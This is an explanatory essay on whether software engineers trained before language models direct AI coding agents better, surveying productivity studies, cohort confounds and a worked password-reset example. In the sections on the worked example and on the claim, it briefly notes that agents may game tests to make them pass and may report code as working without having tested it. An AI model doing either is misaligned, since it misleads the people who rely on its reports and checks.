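# Whether software engineers trained before language models are better at directing AI coding assistants

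## From writing code to directing agents

Until a few years ago, software engineers typed nearly all of their code themselves. Now large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and code, write some of it, and at some companies they write most of it. Engineers spend more and more of their day telling an AI system what to build and checking the result. People in the field disagree about whether engineers who trained before these tools existed are better at this than those who learned with them. The answer matters for hiring, for teaching programming, and for safety, since people still have to catch the mistakes in AI-written software.

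Programs are written as source code, which is text in a programming language such as Python or JavaScript. A codebase is all the source code for one product, and it may run to millions of lines, more than any one engineer has read. A bug is a fault in the code that makes the program do something its makers did not intend, such as charging a customer twice for a double click. To catch bugs, engineers write tests, which are small programs that run part of the product and compare the result with the expected one. A test for a shopping basket might add two items at $5 each and fail unless the total comes to $10. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so a program can pass all of them and still have bugs.

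Engineers usually change a shared codebase by editing a separate copy and opening a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared version. In code review, a colleague reads the changed lines, asks questions, and accepts the proposal or sends it back. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the largest site where teams store code and handle pull requests. It also released the first widely known AI coding assistant.

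### Autocomplete, chat, agents

In June 2021 GitHub (2021) launched a technical preview of Copilot, which ran in the engineer's text editor and used OpenAI's Codex model. As the engineer typed, it suggested the next line or an entire function based on the surrounding code. General release followed a year later at $10 a month, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at $10/Month* (2022). In *The Factory Model*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) calls this generation accelerated autocomplete and stresses that it changed the routine little, because people still wrote code, ran it, debugged it and started again, with less typing. Suggestions came a few lines at a time, and the engineer had to accept or ignore each one as it appeared.

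OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Programmers could now describe a problem in ordinary language, or paste in an error message and ask what it meant, but they had to copy the answers into their editors by hand. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes its staff doing this with short snippets from chatbots between 2023 and 2025. Late 2022 is still a convenient dividing line. A pre-LLM engineer is someone who learned to build software before then, when few programmers used AI assistants.

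Coding agents did away with the copying. An agent is an LLM with tools that let it read files, edit code, and run commands and tests. The output of each command goes back into the model, so if a test fails, the model can use the error message when it makes its next edit. This loop continues until the model treats the task as done. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, followed by OpenAI's Codex CLI in April and Google's Gemini CLI in June. Simon Willison, a long-established programmer and co-creator of the web framework Django, gives these dates in *Vibe engineering* (2025) and credits the tools with making LLMs dramatically more useful for real programming.

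A person watched every step of an early agent's work. Osmani describes later agents that take a written brief, work for anywhere from half an hour to days, and return logs, previews and pull requests. Anthropic measures the same change by how long a task would take a human. In March 2024 its best model could complete software tasks that would take a human about four minutes. A year later it was an hour and a half, and a year after that twelve hours.

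### How much of the code AI now writes

The highest published figures come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic reported in its stock market listing prospectus, filed in October 2026, that Claude made more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Rafael Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reported the figure for the news site Infobae and noted that Anthropic neither defined a "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, nor gave the share of generated code that reaches customers without human retouching. Anthropic had earlier reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared.

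The volume of code has grown even faster than the share. In the third quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) also reports this figure, which doesn't measure how much more useful work engineers did. When Anthropic reported an eightfold rise for the second quarter, it added that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and that the number almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

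Other large developers report lower but similar shares. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approved, up from 50% the previous fall. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the same month that its models wrote or co-wrote a share of its code close to Anthropic's 80%. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) makes clear that there is no good number for the industry as a whole. The closest is from a survey by the software company Sonar, whose 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

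GitHub's records are more recent and cover far more people. Agents opened 110 million pull requests there in September 2026, over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March (Hugo Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). A pull request is only a proposed change, and somebody has to decide what to do with it.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed 300 million recorded work events from 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, they could separate the effect of adoption from general trends. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to the software the firms produced. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

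### One task from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to let customers reset forgotten passwords. Usually, the customer enters an email address, the site sends a link containing a long random code, and the link opens a page for choosing a new password. An agent can produce a working version in minutes.

The engineer begins by *specifying*. A specification states what the software must do, precisely enough to tell a right result from a wrong one. "Add password reset" is not precise enough. A better specification would require that the reset link work once and expire after, say, an hour. It would also require the site to show the same message whether or not an address belongs to a customer, so that a stranger can't find out who has an account by trying addresses. A good agent in late 2026 will probably follow these rules unasked, because they are standard practice. But suppose some customers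 sign in through their employer's system, and a separate password would let them back in after they had left the job. The agent can't take that into account unless someone has written it down where the agent can read it. Chris Dzombak's *What software engineers bring to AI-assisted software development* puts this kind of knowledge about the business and the systems around the code at the top of the list. Osmani warns that agents fill gaps in the requirements with assumptions, and that the assumptions compound.

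The agent reads the codebase and proposes a plan that includes a new library for sending email. The engineer knows that the site already sends receipts through a mail service and tells the agent to use that instead. This is *steering*, which means correcting the work while it is under way, supplying a missing fact, or stopping a run that has gone in the wrong direction. Dzombak compares it to how one engineer pushes back when another's assertion seems off.

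Twenty minutes later the agent has produced a pull request with 400 changed lines and a dozen new tests, all of which pass. The next step is *judging*, or deciding whether to accept the work. The engineer reads the code and the tests, then tries the feature by hand, signing in on a phone and resetting the password on a laptop. The phone stays signed in, so a customer who resets a password because an intruder has got into the account would leave the intruder signed in too. Neither the tests nor the specification covers this, so the engineer adds the requirement and sends the work back. Osmani warns more generally that tests written after the code tend to confirm whatever the code happens to do, and that an agent whose target is passing tests will find a way to pass them. He recommends the old practice of writing the tests first, checking that they fail, and only then letting the agent write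 code until they pass.

A week after release, customers at two large firms complain that their link has expired the first time they click it. The engineer passes the complaint to the agent, which lengthens the time limit from an hour to a day. The complaints continue. *Debugging* means finding why a program misbehaves and fixing the cause, and the first fix was based on a wrong explanation. The engineer sees in the server's log that something opened each link within seconds of the email's arrival, before any customer could have. The two firms run security software that opens the links in incoming mail to check them, and the site counts that visit as the link's single use. The fix is to count a link as used only after the customer has submitted a new password. An agent with access to the log might well have found this too, but somebody first had to doubt that the time limit was the cause.

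Directing an agent involves all four activities, but a person can skip most of them. In vibe coding, a person prompts an AI and tries out the result without reading the code. The password reset would have passed that trial because it works on one device with an ordinary email account. Willison builds small tools this way when little is at stake, and treats production software as a different process.

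### The claim and its rivals

Willison argues that "AI tools amplify existing expertise." Because agents produce working code so quickly, the person directing them has to meet a higher standard, and the practices that get good results from an agent are old ones. An agent can check its own changes if the codebase has thorough tests; without them, it may report that something works when it hasn't tested it. Good documentation helps because an LLM can hold only part of a large codebase in view at a time. Careful records of past changes make an agent's mistakes easy to undo. People who review code quickly have an advantage over people who would rather write it themselves, and experience managing colleagues helps because an agent also needs clear instructions and usable feedback. Willison observes that almost all of this already describes senior engineers.

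Osmani reaches the same conclusion by considering scale. An engineer may run twenty or fifty agents at once, so a vague requirement causes slightly different errors in many places, and a poor architectural decision spreads to everything the agents build. Strong engineers should therefore gain more from the tools than weak ones.

The claim usually also ties the advantage to *when* a person learned. Engineers who trained before LLMs had to write code by hand, break it and fix it, often for years. This supposedly gave them a sense of what goes wrong that someone who has always had an assistant may never develop. Willison writes only about skills and experience, not when engineers acquired them.

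One rival view is that the tools make coding experience matter less. If the agent supplies the method, the person needs to know only the goal, and a nurse may know better than any engineer what a hospital's shift-planning software should do. Anthropic describes its own engineering in roughly these terms, saying that people give Claude an underspecified problem and no longer need to tell it how to solve it. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the coding tasks the company classed as most open-ended, up from about a quarter six months earlier, as judged by another Claude model. Anthropic also now uses an automated reviewer to check proposed changes to its codebase, and calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Even Osmani, who defends the value of expertise, notes that people who have never written code are launching software.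 If this view is right, people who know their subject but have never coded for a living should direct agents about as well as professional programmers do, and any remaining gap should shrink as the models improve.

On the second rival view, long experience may be a handicap. An engineer used to writing every line may delegate too little, or plan a project as if the coding still took weeks. Osmani recalls the move from assembly language to the more abstract language C, after which the people who did well were not the ones who had written the cleverest assembly. Willison partly agrees, since senior engineers now need to update their sense of how long a job takes, along with any settled idea of which jobs an AI can do. If this view is right, newcomers have less to unlearn, and pre-LLM engineers should do worst where they hold on hardest to their old ways of working.

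## What "experience" means in this question

People who say that experienced engineers direct agents better may mean any of four things by "experienced". *Having learned without AI* means having learned to write and repair programs before an assistant could do it for them. *Seniority* is the length and level of someone's professional experience, whenever they gained it. *Domain expertise* is knowledge of the problem the software must solve, such as the rules for scheduling nurses' shifts. *Familiarity with a codebase* means knowing how one product's code fits together and why it is written that way.

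A typical veteran has all four, so it is easy to credit the wrong one. In the password reset example, the engineer told the agent to use the mail service that already sends the site's receipts. That took familiarity with the codebase, which a junior would have after a year on the site but a veteran would lack in their first week. Someone in customer support could have pointed out that some customers sign in through their employer. It is harder to tell which kind of experience led the engineer to doubt that the time limit explained the expired links. That habit may come from years of chasing bugs, with or without AI. Pre-LLM engineers have a lasting advantage over later ones only if the habit requires practice without AI.

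Familiarity with a codebase is easy to overlook, but it can matter a great deal. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites a 2007 analysis of software work records by Boh and colleagues, in which specialized experience with a system raised individual productivity more than other experience did. Researchers estimate this familiarity from the record of who changed which file and when. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, use a formula that, with rounded numbers, reads:

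Score = 5.28 + 0.23 × ln(1 + lines the engineer added) + 0.36 (if the engineer created the file) − 0.29 × ln(lines in the file) − 0.19 × ln(1 + days since the engineer's last change)

An engineer who created a 500-line file, wrote 400 of its lines and last changed it yesterday scores about 5.1. After a year away from the file, the same engineer scores about 4.1, the same as a colleague who added just 25 lines yesterday. The formula doesn't include career length or date of training. It assumes that people know the code they add, which is doubtful when an AI wrote it. Cury and Avelino simulated this effect in 24 popular open-source projects by subtracting a share of each engineer's lines, as if ChatGPT had written them, and most of their scenarios changed the results measurably. They assumed, but didn't test, that people learn less from code they copy.

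Practice with AI tools is a fifth kind of experience, and someone can have it without any of the other four. In *A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education* (2026), twelve of thirteen students surveyed after a course called themselves beginners or said they had only basic programming knowledge. Seven had used AI coding tools daily or intensively before the course.

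### Why nobody can yet separate training from seniority

Suppose a company employs two engineers. One started in 2014, and the other started in 2024 and had an AI assistant for much of their training. Both review the same code change, written by an AI agent, in which the company has planted six faults. The 2014 engineer finds five and the 2024 engineer finds two.

If the difference comes from ten extra years of practice, the 2024 engineer should catch up by about 2036, and the company only has to wait. If it comes from having learned without AI, the 2024 engineer may never catch up, and good reviewers will become scarce as the older ones retire. The company would then have reason to make its trainees work without AI for a while.

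To find out which explanation is right, the company would like to test an engineer with twelve years' experience who trained with AI assistance, but no such engineer exists. In 2026, everyone with an unbroken twelve-year career started in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. Testing more engineers would not help, because those who started in 2014 would all still have both the longer career and the older training. Adjusting statistically for career length would not help either, because the data would include no AI-trained engineers with equally long careers to compare them with.

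| Started work | Experience in 2021 | Experience in 2026 | Experience in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 7 years | 12 years | 22 years |
| 2018 | 3 years | 8 years | 18 years |
| 2023 | none | 3 years | 13 years |
| 2024 | none | 2 years | 12 years |

Within any one column, engineers with more experience always started earlier. That will still be true in 2036, when the 2024 engineer has twelve years' experience, because everyone else with twelve years will also have started in 2024. Demographers have the same problem with age, year of birth and calendar year, since any two of them determine the third. Researchers can compare people across columns, but the comparison then also reflects everything else that changed between those years, including the agents.

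The year someone started work is only a rough guide to how they learned to program. A person hired in 2024 may have taught themselves at thirteen, and a student in 2026 may take a course that bans AI. But ordinary samples contain few such people. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 programmers how long they had programmed with AI and, separately, how long without it. Of the 14 with less than five years' total experience, 12 had spent two years or less programming without AI. The other 34 all had at least two years of programming without AI, and 25 of them had at least five.

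The programmers rated 26 statements about their work, such as whether they controlled the design of the code, once for working with AI and once for working without it. On a five-point scale, the more experienced group's ratings averaged 0.64 points lower with AI, compared with 0.10 points lower for the less experienced group. Perhaps people notice more of a change if they learned without AI, or if they have had long careers. Mali and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate experience from cohort (when people started) or from job role, since eight of the nine students had less than five years' experience.

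The overlap also appears in smaller samples. *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities* (2025) compared 24 beginner and intermediate students as they used ChatGPT on a programming task. The intermediates used it more cautiously, but they had also learned to program before they started using AI. The same problem affects research that divides engineers into juniors and seniors, as *From Junior to Senior* (2026) does, or that asks which group gains more speed from AI.

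In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) grouped engineers by whether they entered the profession before 2022, in 2022 or 2023, or from 2024 on. Fourteen of them worked on small programming tasks with an AI agent while the researchers watched. The tasks raised security issues that the instructions didn't mention, and only two engineers caught any. One was from the pre-2022 group, and the other was from the 2022–2023 group and had about a year and a half of professional experience. The less experienced engineer immediately noticed that the agent's code would let any user edit anyone else's profile. The researchers conclude that specific security knowledge and checking habits mattered, and that neither cohort nor years of experience reliably predicted who would do well.

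That is weak evidence against the claim. With one success among six engineers, one among four and none among another four, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Nobody in it had more than five years' experience, so it included no one like the 2014 engineer. The grouping also looks unreliable, because three of the six engineers in the oldest group listed only two or three years' experience, too few for a continuous career that began before 2022.

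### Who is still in the job

The engineers who started in 2014 and still write software are not a random sample of those who started. Suppose 100 people entered that year. Half could find four out of ten planted bugs and the other half could find six, for an average of five. By 2026, 40 of the weaker half and 10 of the stronger half have left. The remaining 50 find 5.6 bugs on average, even though none of them has improved. Departures can also pull the average down if the best engineers become executives or start companies. Without records of the people who left, a researcher can't tell how much of a veteran's lead comes from selection.

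Selection affects newcomers as well. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Anyone can join the site, and nobody checks for AI use. Yao linked some users to two elite contests, one for university teams and one for school pupils. Both contests ban AI, supervise their finals in person and admit people through qualifying rounds. The practice records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs that its use would probably leave: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick retries while debugging.

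Among users with no link to the elite contests, those who showed this pattern more strongly improved more slowly. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the pattern was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Among users who had qualified, the association was smaller and not statistically significant. For recent entrants who reached the university finals, a larger shift toward the pattern was associated with higher team scores in the AI-free contest, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.055). Yao interprets these results to mean that the qualifying rounds keep out people who let AI do their practice for them and admit people who use it to practice better. If so, a company that hires through supervised, AI-free tests will employ young engineers who differ from most of their generation, and comparing them with its veterans will reveal little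 about AI-assisted training in general.

People also select themselves by deciding whether to use AI at all. Mali and colleagues left nine respondents out of their main analysis because they had never programmed with AI. They rated AI-assisted programming much lower than users did (2.50 against 3.27), and four of them had at least five years' experience. Studies of agent users miss such people, who may be the most attached to their old ways of working.

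### Comparisons that would help

A better comparison would hold career length fixed and vary the training. It could compare engineers who had three years' experience in 2021, and so started work without LLMs, with engineers who have three years' experience in 2026, and so started after ChatGPT came out. If both groups took the same hard test without AI, seniority could not explain a difference in their scores, though changes in university courses or hiring could. Many of the engineers who started in 2023 had finished most of their degrees before ChatGPT appeared, so the comparison would mainly reflect differences in their first years on the job. Students who have had ChatGPT since their first programming class are only now reaching the job market in large numbers.

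The test would have to be AI-free because engineers in 2021 had no coding agents to direct. It could show whether the two groups differ in basic skill, but a separate study would have to establish that this skill helps people direct agents. The comparison would also require saved results from 2021, perhaps from a supervised hiring test or a professional exam.

The study closest to this design is *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), which examined an assignment in a cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon University. The assignment stayed essentially the same for ten semesters, five before ChatGPT and five after. Students had to find the most influential users in a Twitter network, which takes as few as 40 new lines of code. Between fall 2022 and spring 2025, the total number of lines students changed over all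 their attempts rose almost tenfold, and their final programs grew longer. Almost everyone got full marks in nearly every semester, so the scores could not show whether skill had declined. The course banned AI help on the assignment, but students worked unsupervised, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that many used it anyway.

*Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) also found no significant difference in assignment scores between student cohorts, one of which took the course before generative AI. Its students could also resubmit work until it passed all the tests. A useful test of programming skill must be supervised and hard enough that good programmers fail parts of it.

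Other comparisons don't depend on old records. A university could randomly assign students to learn with or without AI, then test both groups at directing agents several years later. Researchers could also compare engineers who started in 2024 by whether their courses banned or allowed AI, although the students who chose each kind of course may differ in other ways. To measure the value of knowing a codebase, researchers could have the same engineers direct an agent in their own product and then in an unfamiliar one, which keeps their training and seniority constant.

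### Expertise in 400,000 Claude Code sessions

A much larger dataset exists on a different question, how far knowing the task helps a person direct an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It includes only interactive sessions, in which a person and the agent take turns, and excludes automated runs and use through other companies' editors. A Claude model read and classified the transcripts, and the researchers saw only aggregate results.

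The model divided the decisions in each session into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it). People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The model also rated each person's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they framed their instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them.

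This rating depends on the task as much as on the person. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by stating exactly which accounting rules a Python script must enforce and catching the case it gets wrong. The scale also mixes kinds of knowledge. Anthropic's example of an expert request shows detailed knowledge of a codebase, while the accountant's expertise is in accounting.

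The study's strictest measure of success is *verified success*. To meet it, the model had to classify the person's goal as achieved, and the transcript had to contain at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, code saved to the project's history, or the person's explicit confirmation. Anthropic compared sessions on the same type of work and subject, in the same month, with a similar estimated market value, and by people in the same broad occupational group (software or other).

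Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, while people rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28–33%. Including partial successes, the figures were 77% and 91–92%. Most of the benefit came from reaching the intermediate level. When a session ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or repeated attempts, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up on 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The experts' troubled sessions also involved more valuable, and so probably harder, tasks, which should have lowered their success rate, so the comparison may understate their lead.

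Claude also did more per prompt for experts, taking about 12 actions in a typical expert session compared with 5 in a novice session. Much of that gap came from differences in the tasks and the people. After adjusting for those differences, each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions per prompt, or about 40% more over the whole scale.

A background in software made less difference. The model could infer people's occupations in about 70% of sessions, using clues such as file names and vocabulary, and had instructions not to treat coding itself as evidence of a coding job. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Both rates rose over the seven months, but the five-point gap stayed the same. When partial successes are included, the rates were 89% and 88%. Managers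 did slightly better than software engineers. This may be because they are skilled at delegating or, as Anthropic points out, because they are more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted.

The expertise effect may well be smaller than it looks, because the model rated expertise from the same transcript that showed how the session went. Someone who flounders after Claude misunderstands a request may look like a novice because the session is failing. The measures of expertise and verified success also overlap, since asking Claude to verify its work raises the expertise rating and can produce the tests that count as evidence of success. The looser measure of success doesn't require such evidence and still shows a clear gap, so this overlap probably isn't the whole explanation. A cleaner study would rate people on their opening instructions alone, or on their earlier sessions.

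Judging from a transcript whether a session succeeded is also uncertain. Anthropic checked its classifications against automatic records of code changes and against a stronger model, but notes that sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, also used a model to read coding transcripts in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). The model's estimates of how long tasks would take people agreed fairly well with human estimates on 34 samples, but the study did not explicitly validate the model's judgments of success and failure.

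Even a correct reading of a session covers only what happened before it ended. Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the code afterward or what went wrong with it. The first version of the password reset passed all its tests, so if the engineer had saved the code and moved on, the session would have looked like a verified success even though the intruder would still have been signed in. If programmers are better than accountants at noticing faults that surface months later, a five-point gap at the end of the session could understate their advantage.

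Occupation is also a poor measure of programming experience. A biologist may have written code for fifteen years, and the US job classification that the study uses counts people who run software departments as managers. The study doesn't record how long anyone had programmed or when they learned, so it can't directly test the claim about engineers trained before LLMs.

The study counts against the view that the person directing an agent no longer needs to know much. It also makes a large, general advantage for professional programmers less likely, at least for the tasks people brought to Claude Code and as measured by the end of a session. A pre-LLM engineer would probably rate as an expert on a payment system they had maintained for years, and as a beginner in an unfamiliar field or language. Someone who started in 2024 and has spent two years on that payment system might well direct an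 agent there better than a veteran who joined last week. And if a working grasp of the task brings most of the benefit, a newcomer may not need twelve years to get that benefit. The study doesn't settle whether people who learn with AI reach that level as readily as people who learned without it.

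## Whether AI narrows or widens the gap between junior and senior engineers

Most studies of seniority and AI coding tools measure who gains more from the tools, which doesn't show whether engineers trained before language models are better at directing AI. A junior can gain far more than a senior and still do worse work with the same agent.

### Gaining more and being better

A simple model keeps the two ideas apart:

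Output with AI = a + b × skill

Skill here means how much a person gets done in a week without AI. The amount the tool adds for every user is a, and b is how much a person's own skill counts once they have the tool. Without AI, a is 0 and b is 1.

Suppose an engineer's output equals their skill without AI and a + b × skill with it, and that a junior has a skill of 4 and a senior has 10. If a = 4 and b = 0.8, the junior's output rises by 80% to 7.2 and the senior's by 20% to 12. The gap shrinks from 6 to 4.8, but the senior is still well ahead. If a = 0 and b = 1.5, both gain 50%, reaching 6 and 15. The senior still produces 2.5 times as much, but the gap grows from 6 to 9. In this second case, a researcher comparing percentage gains could correctly report that AI helped them equally, and one comparing absolute output could correctly report that it widened the gap.

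A tool can also have drawbacks for its users, such as the time they spend writing prompts and checking answers. With a = −1.2 and b = 1.3, the junior stays at 4 and the senior rises to 11.8.

Suppose an engineer's output with AI is a + bs, where s is their output without it. The dispute over experience is about b. If experienced engineers direct AI better, b is positive. If the agent supplies all the skill the job needs, b is close to zero and everyone gets similar results. If old habits get in the way, b is negative, and only then do juniors overtake seniors. Percentage gains don't show which of these is true, because juniors gain a larger percentage whenever a is positive, whatever the value of b.

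The meaning of b also depends on the tool. People using autocomplete still write much of the code, so a high b may show only that good programmers still program well. People using an agent mostly direct it. The Claude Code session study compared how often people succeeded with an agent, so it comes closer than most to measuring b. It found a clear advantage for people who knew the task.

### Juniors gained more from autocomplete

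The first experiments tested the original, autocomplete version of Copilot. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers to write a toy web server in JavaScript as fast as they could, and gave 45 of them Copilot. Each programmer was timed until their code first passed the twelve tests supplied with the task. Among the 70 who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a reduction of 56% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

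The participants averaged six years of coding experience. Each extra year reduced the time saved by about eight minutes, a result that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). But programmers aged 25 to 44 saved more time than the rest. People who started programming late may therefore have benefited most.

The task left experienced programmers little to contribute. The instructions specified what the server should do, everyone could see the tests, and nobody had to fit the code into an existing product. A tool that can write most of such a program unaided helps everyone a great deal.

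*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) examines Copilot's effect on developers in their ordinary jobs. Between September 2022 and December 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers first and to their colleagues later. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests by 26% (standard error about 10 percentage points).

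Only the Microsoft data included seniority. Pull requests there rose by 40% among developers in junior positions and by 7% among those in senior ones. Splitting the developers by time at the company gave a similar result, 39% for the newer half and 13% for the longer-serving half. Both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.13 and p = 0.21), although other measures of output differed in the same direction.

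Even if these differences are real, the juniors may not have overtaken the seniors. A junior who gains 40% overtakes a senior who gains 7% only if the senior started less than 31% ahead. Seniors may well have started behind in number of pull requests, because they often write less code and spend more time on other work, such as reviewing their juniors' pull requests. For the same reason, the number of pull requests is a poor measure of skill.

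Longer-serving developers were also less likely to try Copilot (72% did, compared with 82% of newer ones) and more likely to stop using it after the first month. Cui and colleagues counted everyone who ever started using it, so their figures may understate how much Copilot helped the longer-serving developers who kept using it.

### Veterans gained more on GitHub

A much larger study, Daniotti et al. (2026) in *Science*, found the opposite. It estimated how much of the Python code on GitHub was written by AI up to the end of 2024, and examined whether developers who used AI produced more.

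To recognize AI-written code, the researchers collected functions from 2018, before capable models existed. One LLM described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the human versions from the AI ones. Given one human and one AI function it had not seen before, the classifier rated the AI function as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time. They ran it on 5 million functions by about 160,000 developers in six countries.

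By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Developers who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, and those who had been there longest for 27%. When each US developer's output was compared across quarters, going from no AI use to 29% came with 3.6% more commits, which are saved sets of changes. Senior developers' commits rose by 6.2%, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant change. Seniors also accounted for almost all of a smaller rise in the use of new combinations of software libraries.

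A negative value of a in the model gives this pattern, because the fixed overhead of using the tool can cancel a junior's gain but leave a senior with most of theirs. Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. That is plausible, but the data include only the code people saved, not how they checked it. There are other possible explanations; for example, a student who finishes an assignment in half the time may have nothing more to commit that week.

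AI use was not randomly assigned in this study either. Comparing each developer with themselves over time removes lasting differences between people, but a developer may use AI in a quarter that would have been busy anyway, which would make the estimated gains too large. Errors in the classifier probably make them too small.

In *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, Utrecht University's press statement on the study, Daniotti says, "Beginners hardly benefit at all." The paper supports only the weaker conclusion that the researchers could not detect an increase in beginners' commits. Beginners could still have saved time or attempted harder projects.

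### What changed with coding agents

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied Cursor, a code editor that added an agent in November 2024. His data covered 86,665 developers in 1,000 organizations, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*. After the agent became the default way to generate code in the editor, 24 organizations that already used Cursor merged 39% more code changes a week, relative to eight that did not have it. This increase was measured for whole organizations and can't be traced to particular developers, so Sarkar looked for the effect of experience in how individuals used the agent.

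Sarkar found that developers with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often, even after adjusting for role, sector and seniority. With autocomplete, by contrast, less experienced developers accept more suggestions. Those with 6.6 more years of experience were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to start by asking the agent for a plan, and developers who planned first accepted more of the code that followed.

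The reversal makes sense because an agent, unlike autocomplete, needs a description of the whole job before it starts. Someone who can divide up the work and say clearly what they want should get more usable code. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) quotes Sarkar on a shift toward "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents."

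But accepting more code is weak evidence of directing the agent well. Designers in the same data accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, and they are unlikely to have given better instructions or judged the results better. They may have asked for simpler things or checked less. Experienced engineers might also accept more because they choose jobs that suit the agent, which would itself be a useful skill. The share of merged code that organizations later reversed did not rise significantly in the following six months, so there was no widespread increase in bad code, but this doesn't show whose code was good.

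*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted AI tools. It compared each one with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace. About half a year after developers adopted agents that work alongside them, their commits had risen by 109%, compared with 36% for autocomplete.

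The study doesn't divide developers by years of experience. It divides them into four groups by how active they were beforehand:

| Commits a week before | Gain with agents | Commits a week after | Model with a = 0.6, b = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 217% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 113% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 4.2 | 79% | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| 20.7 | 62% | 33.5 | 33.7 |

The third column applies each group's percentage gain to its earlier average. The results are approximate because Demirer and colleagues averaged each developer's percentage change. The least active developers had by far the largest percentage gain, but it amounted to less than one extra commit a week. The most active gained about 13 a week, so the gap between the two groups grew from about 20 weekly commits to 32. The simple model fits all four groups well if past activity is used in place of skill.

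Past activity is an imperfect measure of experience, though. The data cover only public projects, so a veteran who works mostly on a company's private code and occasionally fixes an open-source bug falls in the least active group, while a student who commits every small change can rank among the most active.

The same study found that much of the extra code never became finished software. Agents that work alongside the developer raised the number of changed lines by 741%, pull requests by 65%, and releases (versions packaged for users) by just 20%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak link" model, in which each stage of production combines what the previous stage delivers with human effort. If AI supplies unlimited code and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at that stage can grow at most by a factor of:

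(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output responds to a larger supply from the stage before, and σ measures how easily that supply can replace human effort. The autocomplete results give a θ of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25, which put the limit at 1.59, so even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. Agents exceeded this limit, increasing the number of files changed by 187%, probably because they also help with the later stages.

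The remaining human work includes reviewing changes, fitting them together and deciding what is ready for users, and senior engineers do most of it at many companies. At those companies, AI could make seniors' time more valuable even as it increases juniors' code output more, because someone must review every additional pull request from a junior. That would fit Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews took longer after firms adopted agents. Demirer and colleagues could not test this possibility because they did not compare releases by seniority.

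### Why the results conflict

The move from autocomplete to agents explains only part of the disagreement. Autocomplete supplies syntax and routine code, which juniors know least well, while agents are more useful to people who can describe a task. But veterans gained more in the GitHub data, which end in December 2024, when few developers had used an agent. Demirer and colleagues also found that less active developers gained more with both kinds of tool. With autocomplete, the least active developers gained 85% and the most active 21%.

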